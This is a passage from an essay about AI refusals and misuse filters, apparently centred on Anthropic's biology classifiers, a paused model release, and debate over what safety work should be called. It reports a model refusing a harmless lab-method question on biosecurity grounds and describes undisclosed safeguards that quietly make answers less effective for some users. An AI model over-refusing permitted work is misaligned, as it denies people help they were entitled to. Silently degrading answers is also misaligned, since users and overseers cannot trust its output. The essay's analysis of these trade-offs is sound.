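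In September they asked several models about a laboratory method for identifying what is infecting a patient. A patient's sample contains far more human DNA than microbial DNA, so technicians first break open the human cells with saponin, a soap-like substance, and destroy the DNA that comes out. They asked how this works and why it works best in very salty conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models whose refusals had not been removed. Quick, a molecular biologist, scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%.

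Quick wrote the only question and graded the answers, so the scores are weak evidence about which model is best. They are good evidence that the refusal achieved nothing, because the question was harmless and the two scientists got a full answer from another model within minutes for a few cents. The scientists advise colleagues whose research the classifier might flag to keep a backup model. When a question is dangerous, the benefit of a refusal by Claude depends on whether an open model could answer it just as well, which is one reason the dispute over open weights is so bitter.

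Two weeks earlier, Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, had reported on the company's collection of cases in which people misused its models. Anthropic can't simply trust scientists, because the people best able to make a weapon are trained in the same subjects as the people the filters annoy. Neither technical vocabulary nor a scientific job shows that a request is innocent.

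### A release that waited for a filter

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported a pause on general release.

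In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 even though its filters were too crude to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology, and it blocked nearly the whole subject. In November, it held new models back instead. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei didn't say whether the classifiers were missing too many dangerous requests or blocking too many harmless ones. A company can always catch more dangerous requests by blocking more harmless ones.

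The announcement shows that refusals have become central to preventing a catastrophe. If a filter on users' requests isn't good enough, the public doesn't get the model. Someone who objects to refusals could fairly call withholding the model the largest refusal, because it denies the public every use of it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) distinguishes misuse from loss of control. Amodei writes that whether people can use an AI to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He also said that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. That restriction did not cause the model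 to refuse any customer's request.

### What a name can honestly claim

Research on whether agents accept being shut down, or whether they deceive their overseers, doesn't decide what anyone may ask a chatbot. A name that covered only this research would separate it from content policy without misleading anyone. "Superalignment" came close, although Leike's team also studied why people could talk a model out of its refusals.

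No new name can honestly separate work on misuse from refusals. A person who builds a filter for questions about pathogens may be trying to keep millions of people alive, but the filter works by refusing users, and it will refuse some who meant no harm. If that person says "I work on existential safety, not censorship", a biologist who has just been refused an answer about soap has reason to doubt the distinction. It would be more honest to defend the filter on the grounds that it covers a very small subject, that mistakes about this subject could be irreversible, and that people can check how often the filter is wrong.

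Constantinides and Quick knew why Claude had turned them down. According to the notice they received, a more capable model had stronger safeguards, which sometimes flag work close to biology research. They were still annoyed, because the question was harmless. A narrower filter would have helped them, but a new name would not have, and a better explanation probably wouldn't have either. The August change to Fable 5 helped people with questions about their lab results more than any change of vocabulary could.

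Companies can also make a refusal depend on who is asking. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic released it to a small group of people who defend computer systems and planned to widen access to others it trusts. This approach would suit a hospital laboratory better than a filter that treats every user as a possible attacker. But the company then decides which scientists to trust, and someone who shares Howard's fear of concentrated power will dislike that more than an occasional wrong refusal.

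The more important reason to explain restrictions is that people can't object to ones they don't know about. Users can see when Fable 5's biology safeguards fire, but Anthropic announced at launch that another set of safeguards would be invisible. To limit the model's usefulness to people developing competing models, these would quietly make its answers less effective. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind, and quoted its estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic argued that they would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms of service. They also protect its business, and Anthropic called both these measures and the filter on biological weapons "safeguards".
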